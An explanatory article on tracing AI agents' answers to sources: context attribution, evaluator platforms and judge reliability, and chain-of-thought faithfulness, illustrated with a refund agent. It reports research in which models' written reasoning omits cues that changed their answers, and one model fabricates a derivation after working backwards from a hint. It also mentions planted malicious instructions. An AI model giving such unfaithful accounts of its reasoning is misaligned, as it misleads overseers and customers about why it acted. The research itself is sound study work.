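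They argue that software which checks for support can't detect answers that came from training. This holds in ordinary use, because when the passage and the model's memory agree, the citation supports the claim wherever the claim came from. They also report that such software did no better than guessing in their experiment, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They had edited the passages to contradict every claim that came from training, and a good checker should have caught those contradictions, so the result reflects flaws in the checkers they tested more than the limits of checking.

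van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for what triggers a citation. They ran it on simple questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and swapped parts of the internal computation between the two runs. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive parts. This would explain why a few planted words can move a citation, though they worked it out on one model and short factual questions.

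The shop can run the date-changing test on any model whose context it controls. It changes 30 days to 60 in every passage and checks whether the agent now approves a return after 41 days. If the agent does, the passages as a group caused the earlier refusal. The shop needs a different experiment to find out which passage caused it.

### Measuring which sources mattered

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the task context attribution, and their method ContextCite works by leaving things out at random. It doesn't use the citations that the model wrote. It keeps the original answer fixed and asks how probable that answer becomes as parts of the context disappear:

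1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Pick a random subset to keep, giving each source an even chance. Write this as a list v, where vᵢ is 1 if source i stays and 0 if it goes.
3. Run the model on the reduced context and compute f(v), the probability it gives to the original answer. The model doesn't have to write anything new.
4. Convert the probability to log odds, g(v) = ln(f(v) / (1 − f(v))). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, and log odds can take any value, which suits a linear fit better.
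5. After repeating this for, say, 32 subsets, fit g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).
6. Read off the weights. Each wᵢ estimates how much source i raises the log odds of the answer.

The penalty makes the fit "sparse" by setting most weights to exactly zero. Without it, 32 measurements couldn't determine the weights of a hundred sentences. Sparsity is a reasonable assumption here because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 subsets of a 98-sentence context were enough to find the two sentences that were mainly responsible. Removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs.

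Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the weights by removing the top-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including scores based on similarity of meaning. The researchers also hid malicious instructions in the context and used ContextCite to trace the bad answers to their source. It ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. For a company that wants to know which retrieved page caused its agent's error, ContextCite is a much better tool than the agent's own citations. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer.

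### When two passages state the same rule

Suppose the refund agent's context contains both the returns policy and a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ), and both say that refunds end after 30 days. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the refusal has only one possible wording. The shop measures its probability with each combination of passages (invented numbers), and fits ContextCite's linear model without the penalty:

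| Passages in the context | Probability of refusal | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and FAQ | 90% | 96% |
| Policy only | 90% | 75% |
| FAQ only | 90% | 75% |
| Neither | 10% | 25% |

Removing the policy changes nothing, because the FAQ still states the limit. Removing the FAQ changes nothing either. Removing both reverses the usual answer.

The usual way to test one source at a time, called leave-one-out, scores each source as the log probability of the answer with everything present minus the log probability with that source removed. Here both passages score ln 0.9 − ln 0.9 = 0, and an engineer might conclude that the refusal had nothing to do with the 30-day rule. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives a procedure for sorting sources by their leave-one-out scores. If no score is positive, the procedure attributes the answer to what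 the model learned in training. That would be wrong for this refusal, since the agent hardly ever refuses with both passages removed.

ContextCite does better because some of its random subsets leave out both passages. The log odds are about 2.2 in the first three rows and −2.2 in the last. The best linear fit gives each passage a weight of 2.2, with b = −1.1, so both passages show up as important. But a linear model can only add effects, so it predicts that removing one passage would cut refusals to 75%, when they actually stay at 90%.

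More copies make this harder. If five passages state the rule, a random subset has a 1 in 32 chance of leaving out all five. If the shop uses 32 subsets, there is a 36% chance that every subset includes at least one of the five, and then the rule appears to have no effect.

Redundancy of this kind is common. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested questions on long documents that combine text with charts and other visuals. For 41% to 56% of the items tested, a region looked unnecessary when it alone was removed, but removing every instance of the fact changed the answer. In experiments on several open models, *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that methods which score each source separately become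 unreliable when sources are redundant. The same problem occurs in teams of agents. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent had an identical clone, and leave-one-out gave useless scores because the clone could always do the removed agent's work.

An engineer can detect redundancy by measuring combinations of passages. For two passages, she computes f(both) − f(policy only) − f(FAQ only) + f(neither), which here is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. If the two effects added up, the result would be zero. A strongly negative result means that one passage can substitute for the other. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) planted interchangeable words in the training data of a text classifier and found that a more general version of this calculation could recover them. The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with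 each added passage, from 32 for five passages to over a million for twenty.

The shop can get most of the benefit with less work by grouping passages that state the same rule and removing or editing each group as a whole. Editing works better than removal because the model may also have learned the rule in training, and removing passages doesn't change that. When Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to separate claims that came from training from claims that came from the passages, it did no better than chance. They think this is because a model can often produce the same date from memory after a passage is removed. Changing 30 days to 60 in the passages separates the two sources, since a model answering from memory would still say 30.

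### Tracing an answer to the training data

If the shop changes every passage and instruction to 60 days and the agent still answers 30, the number probably came from training. The customer might then ask which training text it came from.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, trace a model's output to training data of trillions of tokens. Their system finds the longest stretches of output that occur word for word in the training data, and ranks the documents containing them by how well their vocabulary matches the output's. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) explains that the system uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow. Each step of a search discards half of the remaining positions, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 steps.

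Searching a model's training data for the wording of an answer can show that the developer trained the model on text containing those words. This is useful for spotting copied passages or finding a page that contains the same error as the answer. The search is fast, but someone has to index the entire training set first, and outsiders can't do that if the developer keeps the data private.

Exact matching also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking* tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on stretches of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on stretches longer than 15, because every new name broke the match.

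A matching phrase also doesn't show that a document influenced the answer. "The 30-day window has passed" probably appears on thousands of retail websites, and the model might have written the same words if its developer had left any one of them out of the training data. In the original refusal, the policy was also in the context, so the matching web pages may have contributed only ordinary English. A document can also influence an answer without sharing a phrase with it, for instance by stating the same rule in another language.

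Influence estimates address the causal question of how the answer would change if the developer had trained the model without a particular document. The exact way to find out is to retrain the model without it. One approach, called datamodels, predicts a model's output from which training examples were included. Cohen-Wang and colleagues based ContextCite closely on this approach, and the statistics are nearly the same. But ContextCite requires only one run of a finished model for each random subset of the context, whereas datamodels require training a new model for each random subset of the training data, which is infeasible for a large language model. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating, from the finished model, how a slight change in the weight given to one training example would have shifted the model's parameters and so its answer. They require the training data and the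 model's files, and for large models they rely on heavy approximations that nobody can fully check without retraining.

Redundancy also occurs here, on a much larger scale. If thousands of pages state a 30-day limit, an accurate estimate of each page's contribution may be close to zero, even if the model would never have produced the number without the whole group.

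## What do built-in evaluation tools establish?

Finding which source caused a single answer can take dozens of runs, so a company whose agent sends thousands of answers a day usually has software score them instead. A seller who calls an agent "evaluated" generally means that evaluators have scored some of its answers or runs. The large platforms for building agents now come with evaluators, most of which are model judges.

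### What comes with each platform

Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, has separate evaluators for an agent's steps and for its final answer. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* and Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* list what each one needs and returns. Four of them would suit the refund agent:

| Evaluator | Question | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
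| Intent resolution | Did the agent work out what the customer wanted? | Conversation, response | Score from 1 to 5, pass or fail |
| Tool call accuracy | Did it call the right tools with the right details? | Conversation, tool calls, descriptions of the available tools | Score from 1 to 5, pass or fail |
| Task adherence | Did it keep to its instructions and rules? | Conversation with standing instructions, response with tool calls | Pass or fail |
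| Groundedness | Does the supplied material support the response? | Response and context, ideally also the question | Score from 1 to 5, pass or fail |

Each also returns a short written reason. On the 1-to-5 scales, a score of 3 or more passes unless the developer sets another threshold.

For a support agent with a refund policy, Microsoft suggests starting with the task adherence, intent resolution and tool call accuracy evaluators, plus some safety evaluators. The first two are still in preview, and Microsoft doesn't recommend previews for production workloads. It also tells developers to avoid the groundedness and tool call accuracy evaluators if the agent used the built-in tools for Azure AI Search, SharePoint or web search, because support for these tools is limited. So a shop whose agent reads the refund policy through the SharePoint tool would have little reason to trust a groundedness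 score from Foundry.

*Generally Available* (skohlmeier, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, explains that developers can run the same evaluators while they build an agent, after every change to its code, and on samples of live conversations.

The evaluation tool in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for people who don't write code, is mainly for testing agents before release and after changes. The user writes, imports or generates test questions, with expected answers if there are any. The software can generate 10 questions from the agent's description, or up to 100 from its documents. It then puts the questions to the agent and scores the replies. Some scoring methods are ordinary code, such as checks for a keyword or an exact match, while others compare meaning or rate general quality. *Agent Evaluation in Microsoft Copilot Studio is now generally available* (Efrat_Gilboa, 2026)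 presents the tool as a help in deciding whether an agent will behave "correctly, consistently, and safely — every time". Microsoft is more careful in the product documentation, where it says the tool measures correctness and performance, not safety, and warns that an agent could pass every test and still give an inappropriate answer.

Salesforce's Testing Center also tests agents before release, running batches of up to 1,000 test cases in a sandbox, a copy of the company's system separate from the live one. Each test case pairs a customer's message with an expected response, and the results show which topics and actions the agent chose. Salesforce's *Trust Your Agents*, a training unit written for an older version of the agent builder, doesn't explain how the software decides whether a response matches the expected one. This matters to a buyer because a comparison of wording and a model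 judge make different mistakes.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore can sample and score live traces continuously, or score chosen ones on demand. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026), it had 13 built-in evaluators in March 2026, covering response quality, safety, task completion and tool use. A company can also supply reference answers or the sequence of tools it expects. AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator* defines one evaluator, "faithfulness", as whether the provided sources support the information in the response, which is groundedness. The name is misleading because an answer can get full marks without any test of whether the agent's stated reason was faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

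Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* gives developers templates for writing judges. One template takes a prompt, a summary and a reference summary, and returns a single score from 1 to 5 covering groundedness, instruction following, concision, fluency and agreement with the reference. An ungrounded summary scores 1, and a grounded one that ignores the instructions scores 2. Live answers rarely come with a reference, so this template suits tests before release better than monitoring.

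### Inside a model judge

*GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, a file in Microsoft's evaluation library for its .NET programming platform, contains a complete groundedness judge. Foundry's hosted evaluator may use different wording, but its parts are likely to be similar.

The program puts the context, the user's request and the agent's response into a prompt, adds a rubric, and sends all of it to a model at temperature zero. The rubric defines five scores:

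1. The response has nothing to do with the question or the context.
2. It is on the general topic but doesn't answer the question.
3. It tries to answer but contains incorrect information.
4. It is correct but leaves out details.
5. It is correct and complete.

One of the rubric's examples of a score of 3 is a response that moves a festival from 5 June to 5 July. A 3 passes under Foundry's default threshold. If the shop used this rubric with that threshold, its agent could tell customers that refunds end after 60 days when the policy says 30, and the answer could still pass a groundedness check.

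The file has a second rubric for cases where the developer doesn't supply the user's request. Under it, a response that contradicts the context scores 2, and an accurate one with unsupported additions scores 3. The wrong festival date would therefore score 3 if the judge were given the request and 2 if it weren't, so whether it passed would depend on a technical choice that no customer knows about.

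The judge then writes a few steps of reasoning, a very short explanation, and the score, in that order. It receives only the request, the context and the finished response, so it has no access to the trace, the shop's standing instructions or the agent's internal computation.

### What the judge's reason explains

For the headphones refusal, the judge might write, "The response correctly applies the 30-day limit stated in the context. Score: 5." The judge is prompted to justify the score, so this explains the 5 at most. The judge would have written the same thing if the note about earlier returns had caused the refusal. A shop could easily mistake this explanation for the reason for the refusal and pass it on to the customer.

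In *IntentResolutionEvaluator.cs*, from the same library, the judge has to state the intent that the agent "perceived". In one of the prompt's examples, a user asks how to bake a chocolate cake, the response is "Chocolate cake involves some ingredients", and the sample entry for the perceived intent is "mention of ingredients". The judge can only infer this from the response, although the entry reads like a finding about how the agent understood the request. The agent may have understood the request perfectly but been instructed to keep replies to one sentence.

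When it launched the Foundry name, Microsoft announced that its evaluators now used step-by-step reasoning "to provide transparency and explainability to the evaluation scores". Read literally, this claim is about the scores, not the agent's answers. It is reasonable if "explainability" means that a person can read the rationale and notice, for example, that the judge overlooked a sentence in the policy. But the rationale is generated text like any other, so the claim is too strong if it means that the rationale shows what produced the score. In the .NET library, the judge generates the rationale before the score, so the rationale can influence the score, but it would take an experiment to find out whether it does and how much.

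An experiment that Microsoft ran for another purpose gives a reason for doubt. kaiqi (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents*, describes running the intent resolution judge 100 times on exactly the same input, at temperature zero:

| Judge model | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 34 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 69 | 17 |
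| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 90 | 10 |

GPT-4.1 gave the answer a 3 in forty runs and a 4 in sixty. A rationale for one of the 3s may name a real shortcoming, but the answer had the same shortcoming in the sixty runs that gave it a 4. The scores differed because of chance in the generation, and a judge's output cannot show this. All 500 runs would have passed the answer at the default threshold of 3, so the noise would have been harmless here. At a threshold of 4, GPT-4.1 would have failed it 40% of the time.

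Microsoft's partners sometimes claim more than Microsoft does. In Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026), Lorenze Jay Hernandez of CrewAI praises ASSERT, an open-source evaluation tool, because its records "show why the judge made each call" and make the evaluation feel auditable. It is fair to call the evaluation auditable, since anyone can inspect the test cases, outputs and rationales that ASSERT saves, and dispute a verdict. But the records show why the judge made each call only if the rationales accurately reflect how it reached its verdicts. Microsoft warns in its notes on Foundry's safety evaluators that both the labels and the reasoning given for them can be wrong.

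### How often judges agree with experts

The repeated runs come from a larger Microsoft study of its own judges. The researchers generated 600 conversations, with 3,378 turns, in which an agent used ten mapping tools to answer questions about weather, distances and places. They varied the agent's instructions to make it excellent, average or bad. Five OpenAI models served as judges, and seven human experts applied the same rubrics.

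The experts agreed with one another 89% to 93% of the time on pass or fail, and only 60% to 70% of the time on the exact score. For relevance and tool call accuracy, the best judge models came close to this, according to kaiqi, who gives no figures for the two. Intent resolution went worse, and Microsoft rewrote the evaluator:

| Intent resolution | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts, pass or fail | 66.0% | 75.7% |
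| Precision | 61.6% | 90.5% |
| Recall | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| Agreement among the judge models, pass or fail | 75.6% | 88.9% |

(The post's text also uses the 75.6% when it compares judges with experts, but the table is more specific and probably right.) Precision is presumably the share of the answers passed by the judge that the experts also passed, and recall the share of the answers passed by the experts that the judge also passed. If so, the four figures for each version imply that the experts passed about half of the answers. An evaluator that passed everything would then have agreed with them about half the time, so 66% is a poor result. Version 1 passed roughly half of the answers that the experts failed, and version 2 only about 8% of them, but version 2 also failed 38% of the answers that the experts passed. A shop that mainly wants to catch bad answers would therefore prefer version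 2. To estimate how good its agent is, it would have to correct the results of either version.

kaiqi also reports that the evaluators which gave steadier scores, and on which the judge models agreed more, were closer to the experts, and concludes that a small sample of human labels is enough if the judges are consistent. This is a risky conclusion. All five judge models came from one company, and models with similar training may share a mistake, in which case they would agree with one another and be wrong together.

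Some judges in the study scored more leniently than others, so the choice of judge can decide whether an agent passes. kaiqi also lists self-bias, judges' tendency to favour text from their own model family. The study couldn't measure this, because the agent ran on GPT-4o mini and every judge was also an OpenAI model. Judges also go wrong when they see too little of the conversation. If a customer asks about Paris and then asks "Will it be sunny there tomorrow?", a judge that sees only the second question may mark an answer about Paris as irrelevant.

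Newer models are probably better judges than these, and Microsoft now recommends GPT-5 mini for complex evaluations. But long agent runs were still hard to judge in 2026. Madvil and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did far worse on whole traces than when it judged one span at a time with some extra checks. A score for a single tool call therefore deserves more trust than a verdict on a run of a hundred steps.

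Microsoft has also compared its safety evaluators with human labellers, on a severity scale from 0 to 7. It reports high match rates for sexual and self-harm content and lower ones for violence and hate, but doesn't give the numbers. Without them, even a "high" rate is hard to interpret, because the loosest criterion counts two labels as a match if they are up to two levels apart, and labels picked at random would meet it 53% of the time. Microsoft tells customers not to rely on these evaluators alone.

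### From a pass rate to one answer

Suppose the shop's agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are grounded. The judge passes 95% of the grounded answers and 30% of the ungrounded ones (invented numbers):

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Ungrounded | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

Of the 885 answers that pass, 30, or 3.4%, are ungrounded. If a customer knows only that her answer came from this batch and passed, the chance that it is grounded is 96.6%, up from 90% before the judge checked it. That is a smaller increase than she might expect from the word "passed". A failure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because 45 of the 115 answers that fail, or 39%, are grounded.

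She probably knows more than that about her own answer, in which case the 96.6% may not apply to her. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers went to loyalty members, whose 60-day limit is in a separate document that the agent often fails to retrieve, and 40 of those 100 were ungrounded. At the same error rates, the judge would pass 57 of the members' grounded answers and 12 of their ungrounded ones. A member's answer that passed would then have a 17% chance of being ungrounded, compared with about 2% for everyone else's. Both figures are consistent with the 3.4%, which is an average over members and everyone else.

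The same arithmetic is a problem for skohlmeier's claim that, because the evaluators are identical, a score in testing "means the same thing as a score in production monitoring". The judge may well apply the same standard in both places, but a pass on live traffic is weaker evidence than a pass in testing if loyalty members ask few of the test questions and many of the real ones.

Even if the customer could be certain that her answer was grounded, she wouldn't know why the agent gave it, since the model might have produced the 30-day limit from memory.

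### What repeated tests can justify

Model judges are much better evidence about an agent than about any one of its answers. If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can even correct for them. Let s be the share of grounded answers that the judge passes, f the share of ungrounded answers that it passes, and p the overall pass rate. The share of answers that are really grounded is then

g = (p − f) / (s − f).

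In the example, g = (0.885 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.90, which is correct. If the pass rate on live traffic later drops to 82%, g falls to 0.80. So an imperfect judge can support a claim such as "about nine in ten of our agent's answers were grounded in September", provided that the sample was random and the judge's error rates on live traffic were the same as when the shop measured them.

Sampling isn't always random. Foundry now has a preview feature that picks the "most signal-rich interactions" from live traffic and evaluates those. This is a sensible way to look for problems on a limited budget. But the pass rate on such a selection is a poor estimate of the pass rate for all traffic, because the feature selects unusual conversations.

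Tests also catch regressions, meaning changes that make an agent worse. Say the shop rewrites the agent's instructions, and its pass rate on 1,000 test questions falls from 88.5% to 85.0%. The 95% interval for the drop is about 0.5 to 6.5 points, so the agent has very likely become worse. On the 100 questions that Copilot Studio can generate, a fall from 88 to 85 could easily be chance, because the interval extends roughly 10 points either side of the measured drop. On Copilot Studio's quick set of 10 questions, one changed answer moves the score by 10 points.

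If nothing but the instructions changed between the two runs, the drop also shows that the new instructions caused the answers to get worse on questions like these. The judge has to stay the same as well, which the shop can't fully control. AWS says in *Evaluators* that customers can't modify the built-in evaluators but that it will keep improving them. A score might therefore drop because AWS made the judge stricter. The shop can rule this out by saving the old answers and having the current judge score them again.

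Tests that vary a single input support causal claims about a class of cases. Suppose the shop suspects that notes about earlier returns lead to refusals. It takes 200 borderline refund requests from customers with such notes, makes a copy of each without the note, and runs the agent on both versions. No judge is needed, because software can simply count the refusals (invented numbers again):

| Version of the request | Requests | Refusals | Share |
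|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Without the note | 200 | 96 | 48% |

The difference is 17 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 27. The shop can now say that these notes cause refusals among borderline requests. No trace, citation or groundedness score could support such a strong causal claim, and the shop needs it to decide whether the agent should see the notes.

One of the 130 customers who were refused a refund will still want to know whether the note caused the refusal. If notes never make the agent more lenient, they account for about 34 of the 130 refusals, but nobody can tell from the totals which ones. An engineer has to run a counterfactual test on her request to learn more about her case.

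Copilot Studio nearly has such experiments built in, because it can run the same test set under different user profiles. If the agent refuses one user's request and approves the same request from another, the profile made a difference. But a profile can also determine which documents the agent may open, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agent responded to who the user was or to what it could read.

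### What a company has to disclose with a score

An agent could score 94% on groundedness because it is excellent or because the judge is lenient. A reader can't interpret the score without knowing the test set, the judge, the threshold and the judge's error rate.

The company should state how many questions were in the test set and where they came from. If software generated them from the agent's own documents, the documents will answer most of them, but customers also ask many questions that the documents don't answer. The company should also name the judge's model and version, publish the rubric, and state what the judge saw, since leaving out the user's question can turn a pass into a fail. It should state the passing score too. If 60% of answers score 4 or 5 and another 34% score 3, the company can report a pass rate of 60% or 94%, depending on whether a 3 counts as a pass. Copilot Studio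 keeps a record of every run with the test set, the user profile, the date and each grader's results, which Efrat_Gilboa recommends as evidence for regulated industries. The record is good evidence that the tests took place, but as she describes it, it doesn't include how often the graders are wrong.

The shop could honestly write: "In September 2026 we drew 1,000 refund conversations at random. A model judge, whose version and rubric we publish, scored 88.5% of the answers 4 or higher. On answers labeled by experts, it gives such scores to 95% of the grounded answers and 30% of the ungrounded ones. From these rates, we estimate that 90% of the answers in our sample were grounded."

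Measuring the error rate takes the most work, because people have to label answers by hand. If the shop labels 100 answers at random, only about 10 will be ungrounded. If the judge passed 3 of those 10, the estimate of f is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 60%. The share of ungrounded answers among those that passed could then be from 1.3% to 6.6%. To narrow this range, the shop can test the judge on 100 answers that experts have found to be ungrounded. If the judge passes 30 of them, the interval for f shrinks to about 22% to 40%.

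## Does a model's written reasoning show why it answered as it did?

Many current models work through a request in writing before they answer it. This text is called a chain of thought, and an evaluator that scores only finished answers ignores it. For the headphones, the refund agent might write: "Delivered 2 March. Today is 12 April, so 41 days have passed. The policy allows 30. I should refuse."

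A model's written reasoning is potentially better evidence of why it refused than the "because" in the refusal itself. The reasoning is already in the context when the model writes its answer, so it can influence the answer, but it doesn't have to. The model may lean towards refusing before it writes any reasoning, and then produce steps that lead to a refusal.

### Planting a cue

To find out whether reasoning leaves out something that mattered, researchers often plant a cause of their own:

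1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to D.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

The first three steps are a counterfactual test, which shows that the cue changed the answer, provided the answer doesn't often change to D for other reasons. In the fourth step, the researchers compare the model's account with a cause they already know, which they can't do for an ordinary answer.

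Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

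Those models reasoned only because someone prompted them to. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They put an answer in the prompt. When the models adopted it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Other experiments give very different rates. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Chua and Evans, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the special training. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading cue had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. Its figures imply that the reasoning mentioned the cue in about 88% of these cases. A rate like 25% therefore describes one model with one set of cues, and a customer can't use it to judge how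 likely the reasoning behind her refusal is to leave out something important.

Telling the model to report every cue isn't a good remedy, because models with that instruction also report cues that aren't there.

### The case against reading reasoning as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue in a position paper, first published in July 2025, that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They use that term to mean being able to get faithful explanations of a model.

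The revised version of the paper sets four conditions for faithful reasoning. The steps have to matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The answer has to depend only on the steps. The reasoning has to disclose every critical cause. The steps also have to be sound, for example logically correct.

The last condition, soundness, shouldn't be a strict requirement. Barez and colleagues call all four conditions necessary, but they also say this one isn't strict, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. If the refund agent refuses a refund because it miscounted the days, an accurate account of the refusal has to include the mistake.

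Researchers have also described two kinds of failure that don't involve planted cues. In one, the model makes an error and silently corrects it. For example, it might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then write "We add the hypotenuse length of 13". Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so something other than those steps must have produced the 13. In the other, the model reaches the answer by a shortcut, such as a memorised pattern, but writes out a longer method.

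Barez and colleagues attribute these failures to the fact that a network computes many things in parallel, whereas text is a single sequence. Asked for the square root of 144, a model might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure and match the question to similar ones from training, all at the same time. The written reasoning describes at most one of these routes. If an experimenter deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model can still answer 12 by another route. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes mostly from smaller models, so their explanation is a plausible hypothesis rather than an established cause.

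Barez and colleagues show that researchers often treat a model's reasoning as an explanation. They had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by what each claimed, and 21.7% relied on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did. The figures for single fields are rough. In the first version of the study, which used a different classification, 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems (63%) treated chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. In the revised version, 14 of 37 (38%) relied on it as a true account of the computation.

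The claim that written reasoning isn't sufficient is well supported, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to establish it. The claim that it isn't necessary is argued less fully but is easy to accept. For example, the shop can run its test with a changed delivery date without reading any reasoning. Barez and colleagues also say that reasoning is "frequently" unfaithful, and much of the evidence for that comes from planted cues.

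### An incomplete account or a false one?

Suppose a customer asks to return a kettle after 25 days, and the agent approves. The shop then adds a comment to the order record: "Team lead thinks we should refuse this one." The agent now refuses. In its reasoning, it writes that the kettle shows signs of use and that the policy excludes used goods, but it doesn't mention the team lead.

This reasoning might be incomplete, if the agent did respond to the signs of use but would not have refused without the comment. Or it might be false, if the signs of use had nothing to do with the refusal. The planted-cue test gives the same result in both cases. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have therefore often mistaken incompleteness for unfaithfulness.

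They first repeated the usual test on three small models. One cue was the professor's opinion, another was a tag in the prompt's metadata, and the third marked the suggested option with black squares. When a cue changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time in every combination of model, cue and question set, and nearly always for the metadata and the squares.

Zaman and Srivastava then ran two other tests on the reasoning that had failed. In the first, they replaced all of the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It did in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In the second, they trained the model to forget a single step and checked whether the answer it gave without any reasoning changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting one of the steps changed that answer in at least half of the texts they could test.

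These tests are easier to pass than the first. Reasoning passes the dots test if it made any difference to the answer, and the forgetting test if a single step did. The agent's reasoning about the kettle could pass both and still mislead the customer about why she was refused. But the results are evidence against the view that such reasoning has no effect on the answer.

Their next argument is that a model which leaves a cue out once may mention it on another try. They drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the cue. If n samples switched to the planted answer and c of those mention the cue, the estimate for one question is

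1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor cue, one model came close to 90% at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. With the metadata and the squares, more samples hardly helped.

The chance of at least one mention can never fall as k grows, though Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as a sign of incompleteness. If a model mentioned the cue in 13% of its reasoning texts on every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 texts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A customer who receives one answer with one reasoning text would still have only a 13% chance of finding the cue in it.

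The written reasoning of these models sometimes includes a cue such as a professor's opinion, but almost never a tag in the metadata. A note in an order record looks more like the tag, so the shop has reason to worry that its agent's reasoning would leave out such notes too.

The judge used to detect mentions of the cue was also weak. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the cue, and it flagged only 31% of the texts that did. If these figures all come from the same sample, about 16% of the texts mentioned the cue, so always answering "no" would have matched the human labels 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on texts without any of the cue's words, and the conclusions from those tests held. False detections could still account for part of the rise with more samples.

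Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates the effect that a cue has through the reasoning from the effect it has directly. For the kettle, the shop would swap reasoning texts between the two versions of the request (invented numbers):

| Order record | Reasoning the model is given | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | Written without the comment | 10% |
| Comment present | Written without the comment | 25% |
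| No comment | Written with the comment present | 60% |

The direct effect is 25 − 10 = 15 points. The indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 60 − 10 = 50 points, so most of the comment's influence would pass through reasoning that never mentions it.

Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind for every small model and question set with the professor cue, even though they kept only reasoning that didn't mention the professor. Results for two larger models were mostly similar, but with the metadata cue one of them had a negative indirect effect, meaning its reasoning made the planted answer less likely.

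The reasoning in these experiments often helped to produce the answer, but that doesn't make it a true account of why the model argued for that answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation in which a made-up value of 0.8 led to 4, and researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had worked backwards from the hint. Such a derivation can still have a large indirect effect, because anyone who trusts the 0.8 will arrive at 4.

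Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) show in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* how easily reasoning can lead a reader to an answer. They gave five models one another's reasoning on 100 medical calculation problems, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and they sometimes agreed on the same wrong answer. The models that received the reasoning had no access to what led the first model to write it.

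Zaman and Srivastava have shown that a missing cue doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false, though they don't claim that all reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues have shown that a reader can't rely on the reasoning to include the factor that decided the answer. These findings are compatible, and the revised version of the position paper comes closer to the critics' view by calling reasoning that omits a shortcut "lossy, not false". Experiments inside models are consistent with both findings. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* reports that the concepts that drive an answer don't always appear in the reasoning.

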